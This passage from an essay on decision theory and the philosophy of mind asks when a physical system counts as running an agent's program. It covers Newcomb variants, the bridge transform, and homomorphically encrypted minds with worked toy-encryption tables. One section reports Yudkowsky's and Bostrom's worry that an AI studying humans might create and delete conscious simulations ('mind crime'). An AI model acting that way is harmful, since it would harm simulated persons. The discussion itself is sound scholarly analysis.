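The probability that the program is unrealized is therefore at most 2(1 − p). At 50% accuracy this limit is 1, so the box may have nothing to do with the agent. The limit is 0.6 at 70% accuracy, 0.2 at 90% and 0.02 at 99%. It is the same whether the predictor uses a simulation, a table or a proof, because the calculation doesn't depend on the method.

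A predictor can be accurate without meeting the condition "whichever way the agent would choose". Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Suppose that 90% of philosophy students take both boxes, and that the oracle leaves the opaque box empty for all of them. It is then right about 90% of them. But for any one of these students, the box is empty whatever she would do, so the two rows of the table are identical, and her program may be entirely unrealized.

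An agent that doesn't know how the predictor classifies it may know only that the box was full for 90% of those who took one box and empty for 90% of those who took both. It can easily make the mistake of writing this into its hypothesis as though the box depended on its own choice. The transform then gives 0.2 for a predictor that uses bowling scores as well. Even a lesion could count as partly running the agent if the agent wrote the medical statistics into its hypothesis in the same way. The transform doesn't distinguish logical dependence from correlation, so the agent has to make that distinction when it writes the hypothesis.

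If the hypothesis is right about this, ignoring how the predictor makes its forecast is an advantage when the agent only has to choose. The agent usually can't see inside the predictor, and its choice has the same consequences whether the forecast came from a simulation or a proof. For Kosoy and Appel's agent, the opaque box is an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a million dollars with probability 0.9, so the agent takes one box.

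Treating a simulation and a proof alike looks like a fault if we want to know whether the predictor contained a thinking agent, but a more detailed hypothesis can recover much of the difference. We could include the predictor's equipment in the physical states. Neal mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after a perfect simulation. The box alone might then give a limit of 0.2, but with the simulator's memory included the limit is 0. We could also add programs that return the contents of the agent's memory after each minute of deliberation. A simulation fixes all their outputs, while a proof about the final line need not fix any of them. So we can use the transform to distinguish a simulation from a proof, but we have to decide that the intermediate steps matter.

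### Money in a box that was never full

The transform's indifference to method affects selfish agents in a stranger way. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor adds the million only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the predictor is always right. Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent counts only the best of the histories it experiences, and applying their definitions gives:

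| On seeing both boxes full | What happens in the room | Best history experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | The agent gets $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | The million is missing, and the agent gets $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the agent would take both, the physical state fixes how it would have responded to full boxes, because the million is missing. The history in which the agent sees full boxes and takes both therefore counts as experienced. So the agent plans to take both, and the instance in the room ends up with $1,000.

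A selfish agent can incur the loss of a situation in which it was merely simulated. Kosoy and Appel call this an artifact and expect that agents that aren't selfish can avoid it. If the predictor used a simulation, somebody arguably saw the full boxes. But the table is the same if the predictor used a proof, in which case nobody saw them.

Ogren notes that the conservative transform lets a selfish agent weigh its histories in other ways. Adding them up still favors taking both boxes, which scores $1,002,000 against $1,000,000 for taking one, but averaging them favors taking one, because taking both then scores only $501,000.

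### Forecasting a person

If the agent's code describes a person, running it may harm somebody. In the essay "Nonperson Predicates" (2008), Yudkowsky worries that an AI trying to predict humans might build models so detailed that they are people, then delete them when it finishes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls harm to minds inside a computer "mind crime", and gives the example of an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology.

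Avoiding the harm requires learning what a person would do without running the person. This is clearly possible for crude forecasts, like those of Aaronson's key-guessing program. Ogren thinks a physicalist agent that cared about the simulated person would look for such forecasts on its own, since one can partly know a result without running the whole computation. Knowing that someone would take one box gives a single bit of information and may leave open nearly everything the person would think and feel while deciding. Nobody knows how accurate such forecasts can become before the predictor has to reproduce the person's thoughts as well.

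Ogren adds that too much fear of simulating people might keep an agent from learning, and suggests letting the agent ignore the harm of such simulations on one trusted computer. But the agent would probably run its most detailed simulations on that computer.

Yudkowsky's proposal requires a test that may wrongly flag harmless programs but never clears a program that is a person. It doesn't require a definition of a person. Neither version of the bridge transform provides such a test. The liberal transform never rules a computation out, so it would clear nothing. The conservative transform might clear a program and then reverse that result under a more detailed description, after the simulation has already run.

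## A computer that runs the agent in encrypted form

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without first decrypting it, which ordinary encryption doesn't allow. The result is also encrypted, and only the owner of the key can decrypt it. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first scheme that can handle any program. If someone runs the agent's code this way, the computer's memory looks random to everyone who lacks the key, and the criteria give different results for whether the world runs the agent.

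### Computing on hidden bits

Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, simplify Gentry's construction until we can work through it by hand. The key is a prime number p. To encrypt a bit x, we add a multiple of the key:

c = x + p × q,

where q is a nonzero whole number that we choose afresh each time. To decrypt c, we divide it by p and keep the remainder. If the key is 101, the number 708 stands for 1, because 708 = 1 + 101 × 7, and 404 stands for 0.

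Sums and products of encrypted numbers also have the right remainders. For example, 404 and 708 have remainders 0 and 1 when divided by 101, and their product, 286,032, has remainder 0, which equals 0 × 1. Multiplying two bits gives AND, and subtracting a bit from 1 gives NOT. Any program with finite memory can be built from these two operations.

The push-button lamp is such a program. If s is the lamp's state and b is 1 when someone presses the button, the next state is s + b − 2sb. A computer can apply this formula to the encrypted numbers:

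| Tick | Button | Encrypted button | Encrypted lamp | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 404 | 0 (Off) |
| 1 | Pressed | 708 | −570,952 | 1 (On) |
| 2 | Not pressed | 202 | 230,093,858 | 1 (On) |
| 3 | Pressed | 304 | −139,666,971,502 | 0 (Off) |

The computer never uses the number 101, and the last column exists only for someone who knows it.

This scheme isn't secure. Anyone who guesses that 404 stands for 0 and 708 for 1 can subtract the 1 from 708 and find the key, 101, as the greatest common divisor of 404 and 707. Gentry's schemes add a small random error to each number to hide the common factor. The errors grow with every operation and would eventually make the bit unrecoverable, so the computer regularly reduces them by running the decryption program in encrypted form, with an encrypted copy of the key.

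Most such schemes rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about specially structured lattices much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. But according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks to break current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the special structure, and homomorphic schemes can use those lattices, though they run more slowly.

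### A key in another galaxy

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson credits a thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker. Someone simulates your brain in encrypted form on a computer and hides the only copy of the decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to turn random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asks whether the computer is nonetheless producing your consciousness.

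Aaronson tentatively suggests that a system is conscious only if it constantly amplifies microscopic fluctuations into irreversible records. An ordinary digital computer doesn't qualify, because we can describe everything it does in terms of bits and treat the fluctuations as noise. A machine that did qualify might be impossible to encrypt completely, since its fluctuations would remain unencrypted and leak information. This speculation is about consciousness, and an agent that consists of a program still needs another way to determine which digital computers run it.

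Aaronson returned to encrypted minds in 2022, in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. The physicist Leonard Susskind had described a quantum computer that holds an encoded universe with a black hole in it. Working out what is inside the black hole from the encoded state seems to take exponential time, even for a quantum computer. But Alice could upload her mind to the computer, enter the encoded universe, fall into the black hole and see what is there. This looks like a counterexample to the conjecture that quantum computers can efficiently simulate everything in nature.

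Daniel Gottesman found a parallel case without black holes. Alice has encrypted emails and a public key, which lets anyone encrypt data but not decrypt it. She uploads her mind to an ordinary computer, encrypts the upload with the public key and lets the encrypted Alice read the encrypted emails. Presumably she sees them in plain text, but getting their contents out would take as long as breaking the encryption. In Susskind's case, Alice can return if the computer reverses the whole computation, but she then forgets what she saw.

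Aaronson does not think either case refutes the conjecture. From the outside, each computer takes only ordinary steps, and whether anyone has solved a hard problem depends on "which physical systems get to count as instantiating her". One commenter proposed encrypting everyone who wants the answer, so they could all talk to Alice. Aaronson replied that this might depend on whether there is any consciousness inside the encryption.

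### Moving the key away

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that there probably is, even if nobody has the key. The argument assumes that digital computers can be conscious, that each physical state of the universe goes with exactly one mental state, and that nothing in physics can break the encryption in a feasible time. It then has three steps:

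1. **The key is nearby.** Encryption is then just another layer of software. Suppose a company encrypts its simulated workers to spare them the experience of working, then decrypts what they produce. If the workers had no experiences, the company could get papers about consciousness from a process without any.
2. **The key is far away.** Moving the key by a centimetre should make no difference, and neither should repeating this until it is a light-year away. If the experiences disappeared on the way, the company could still fetch the key and decrypt the results of conscious work that nobody had experienced.
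3. **The key no longer exists.** Destroying an object a light-year away shouldn't change what a mind experiences now. If it did, and someone later guessed the key, the experiences would presumably have to stop and start again.

The argument is convincing for any criterion that depends only on the computer. A homomorphic computer never uses the decryption key itself, so its memory goes through the same states in all three cases. But some criteria also depend on the rest of the world, and they may give different results in the three cases.

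Taylor draws a further conclusion. An encrypted mind knows, say, that it is looking at a lit lamp. An observer who knew the complete present state of the physical world could not work this out in any feasible time. Taylor allows that reality might contain more than physics, for instance if our universe is a simulation, and sees three possibilities:

- **Mind exceeds reality.** Even someone who knew everything real could not efficiently work out what the mind experiences.
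- **Reality has more computing power than physics.** We could simulate a cellular automaton whose inhabitants rely on encryption that our quantum computers can break, and we might be in the inhabitants' position ourselves.
- **Reality contains more information than physics.** What a mind believes might be a basic fact, in addition to the facts about particles.

Taylor finds it hard to accept that mind exceeds reality, because producing the mind's experiences would then take a hard computation that doesn't happen anywhere. Taylor sees the fewest conceptual problems with the idea of extra computing power, but under that idea it is puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe with only quantum computers. If reality exceeds physics in either way, strict physicalism is false.

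The commenter J Bostock thinks the possibility Taylor likes least is the most intuitive, and sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to work out its contents efficiently. Another commenter argues that, similarly, it may be infeasible to calculate from the state of every particle in the air exactly how a rainbow looks to someone, but we don't conclude that the rainbow exceeds physics. Taylor replies that nobody knows whether the rainbow calculation is hard, and that encryption only makes an existing problem more obvious.

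The objection seems right. Physics can determine a fact without providing a quick way to find it out. The run also isn't missing a hard computation, because the computer carries out each of the agent's steps without decrypting anything. Decrypting the run is hard, but running the agent in encrypted form is not.

Bostock also suggests that an observer who can find the causal structure of an ordinary brain could find it in an encrypted one, since encryption only relabels the states. Taylor answers that encryption makes searching for the right labels infeasible. Adele Lopez thinks we can set consciousness aside and consider a simulated robot that knows facts about its surroundings. Many mappings would connect the physical states to what the robot knows, but in practice a preference for short mappings would settle which one to use. The abundance of mappings is the triviality worry again, which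 another commenter raises directly by asking whether any string of bits encodes every mind under some key.

### One ciphertext, two runs

Wegloop and Vach show that a single string can indeed encode two runs. With their scheme, we can choose a number that stands for one bit under the key 3 and for any bit we like under the key 5:

| Number | Remainder with key 3 | Remainder with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
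| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure that runs the encrypted program doesn't depend on the key, so one computer can run two lamps at once. Both start Off, represented by the number 15. At the first tick, the button number is 10, which means "pressed" under key 3 and "not pressed" under key 5. The formula gives 15 + 10 − 2 × 15 × 10 = −275, which means On under key 3 and Off under key 5. At the next tick, the button number is 6, which means "not pressed" under key 3 and "pressed" under key 5. The new lamp number is 3,031, which means On under both keys.

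Wegloop and Vach try to derive a contradiction from this. Let P be a program that responds to every video exactly as a certain person would. Video A shows someone asking for the person's name, and video C shows a cat playing with yarn. Choose a ciphertext B that decrypts to A under one key and to C under the other. They make two assumptions:

- Systems that produce the same outputs from the same inputs have the same experiences.
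- The experience in a run depends only on the program and its input, not on how anyone produced the input.

Suppose we encrypt A, run P in encrypted form and decrypt the result. From the outside, the whole process behaves like the person being asked for a name, so by the first assumption it has that experience. If we encrypt C with the other key, the process has the experience of watching the cat. But in both cases the computer does the same thing with B, so by the second assumption the two experiences must be the same. Since they are different, Wegloop and Vach conclude that a simulation of a person doesn't have the person's experiences.

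The contradiction needs a third premise, that a run gives rise to only one experience. Wegloop and Vach consider the alternative, that a run produces every experience we can interpret it as simulating. They reject it because we could then interpret almost any physical process as simulating almost anyone. For example, if we shake a box of sand and are free to choose which grains represent the input and output, we will almost immediately find some that turn the right input into the right output, because the number of ways to choose the grains grows much faster than the number of possible outputs.

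But the two lamps don't imply that sand simulates people. The chosen grains fit one input and one output, and would almost certainly give the wrong answer for a different input. The encrypted lamps give the right answer for every series of presses, under both keys. They are also independent, since every pair of lamp states has a number that stands for it. This resembles Shagrir's gates, which can run two automata at once, and Mallah's counting rule would give two instances here, as it would for two separate computers.

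The second run also takes up space. A number with ten independent bits hidden in it, one for each of ten keys, must have at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values. We therefore can't encode every mind in one short string by choosing suitable keys.

### Does the mapping include the key?

Chalmers's criterion counts the encrypted computer as running the agent whether or not anyone has the key, because it requires a suitable mapping to exist but doesn't require anyone to know it. Each encrypted bit has its own place in memory, and the same rule, "divide by 101 and take the remainder", maps every place to its bit. The transitions also hold for states that never occur. If the lamp number had started at 405 instead of 404, the lamp would have started in On and the first press would have turned it off.

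The toy scheme fares worse under Mallah's criterion. The lamp number gets longer at every tick because it retains information about all the earlier numbers, much like the notepad that recorded every press. Refreshing would keep the number at a fixed length, so it could no longer hold a complete record. It might still hold more than the bit itself, and how much that extra information mattered would depend on the ranges into which the mapping groups the numbers.

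The key makes a large difference to whether a translator meets Aaronson's limit. A translator with the key needs only one division per bit, far less work than running the agent. Without the key, it first has to break the encryption, which takes much longer than running the agent if the scheme is secure. Aaronson's condition requires only that a good enough translator exist, and one with the right key built in does, even if nobody could ever find it.

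However, Aaronson's limit applies to families of ever larger problems. Secure keys have to grow with the problem, so no single program can contain all of them. Some models of computation give a program extra information for each problem size, which complexity theorists call advice. If the translator may receive the key as advice, the encrypted agent counts as running. If it may not, the answer depends on whether the encryption is secure, which nobody has proved for any homomorphic scheme.

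Finney's test gives a number, because the extraction program has to decrypt what it finds. Suppose the key has 4,000 bits:

| Where the key is | What the extraction program needs | Added length |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the computer | Short directions to the key | A few dozen bits |
| A light-year away | Longer directions | Up to about 180 bits more |
| Nowhere | The key itself | 4,000 bits |
| Nowhere, but only one key fits the data | Instructions to try every key | Perhaps a few hundred bits |

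Taylor's second step therefore fails under Finney's test. If the extraction program locates the key by its coordinates, each doubling of the distance adds about three bits and reduces the agent's weight by a factor of about eight. Taylor objects that such a gradual decline would make no difference to behaviour. Finney's view already implies that people who are harder to find have less weight, so its supporters would not see this as a new problem.

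Destroying the key can reduce the weight by a factor of up to 2^4,000, but the encrypted agent still gets far more weight than the rock. In the earlier example, printing the observer's state directly took a million bits, while reading it from an encrypted brain takes only about 7,000. The loss is usually much smaller than 2^4,000, because the prior does not depend on running time. If only one key turns the data into an orderly run, a short program can find that key by trying them all.

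An agent that follows Dai or Slepnev doesn't need these measurements to choose an action. If someone later decrypts the result and acts on it, the world depends on the agent's decision, and the agent may be able to prove this. If the key is permanently lost, nothing outside the encrypted run depends on what the agent decides there.

### The bridge transform and the key

Kosoy and Appel's definition treats the key like any other part of the physical world. The calculations below, which are not theirs, apply the overlap rule to a one-bit program whose output the agent knows nothing about.

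The simplest encryption XORs the output with a random bit, using a fair coin toss as the key. A register stores the output unchanged if the coin lands heads and reversed if it lands tails. The register alone may not realize the program, just as the lamp did not when the agent averaged two opposite hypotheses about the lamp before applying the transform.

The result depends on what else the physical state contains:

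| Physical state | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Limit on "unrealized" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register only | 0 or 1, each ½ | 0 or 1, each ½ | 1 |
| Register and coin | Heads and 0, or tails and 1 | Heads and 1, or tails and 0 | 0 |
| Register only, but the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 | 0 with probability 0.7 | 0 with probability 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the key is recorded anywhere that the hypothesis covers, even in another galaxy, the program is certainly realized. Destroying the key can change this if Φ contains only momentary states. If Φ contains whole histories, as in Ogren's example of a cellular automaton, destroying the key does not remove it from the physical state. The output can then stay unrealized only if the hypothesis leaves out the coin.

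XOR with random bits can hide a finished result perfectly, but Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this takes a key at least as long as the message. A homomorphic scheme uses one short key for a whole run, so the encrypted data usually determine the key in principle. In the lamp example, 404 and 708 must each leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by the key, and 101 is the only odd prime for which they do. The numbers in memory therefore determine whether the lamp is on, even after everyone has forgotten the key. Similarly, if a secure scheme's public key fits only one decryption key, each ciphertext has only one possible plaintext, and the agent's response is realized even if decrypting it would take longer than the age of the universe. The number that encodes two lamps likewise realizes both of them if the hypothesis includes the arithmetic that connects each lamp to its key.

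Kosoy, by contrast, wrote in a comment on Aaronson's 2022 post that infra-Bayesian physicalism should allow a rigorous proof that Alice experiences nothing inside the encryption, unless she knows the decryption key or has enough computing power to search for it. Alice's hypothesis contains only the mathematics she knows. She can't predict how the encrypted states would differ if she behaved differently, so to her they are more or less random. Kosoy suspects that the same holds for observers inside black holes.

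The two verdicts differ because the calculation above puts complete knowledge of the encryption into the hypothesis. Suppose instead that the encryption is a second program in Γ, and that Alice has Knightian uncertainty about whether it leaves a bit unchanged or flips it. The register then fixes only a relation between the two programs, like the lamp that was lit exactly when two outputs differed, and not what Alice's own program returns. If she learns how the encryption works, the same register realizes her program, although nothing in the computer has changed.

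The same difficulty arose with the rock that never changes, where the verdict also depended on which mathematical facts the hypothesis included. It matters more here because a realistic agent will never know all the mathematics of a secure encryption scheme. Under Kosoy's verdict, an agent without the key should conclude that it isn't inside such a computer. An encrypted copy of the agent would reason the same way and reach the same conclusion, and anyone who later decrypted the run could read that conclusion.
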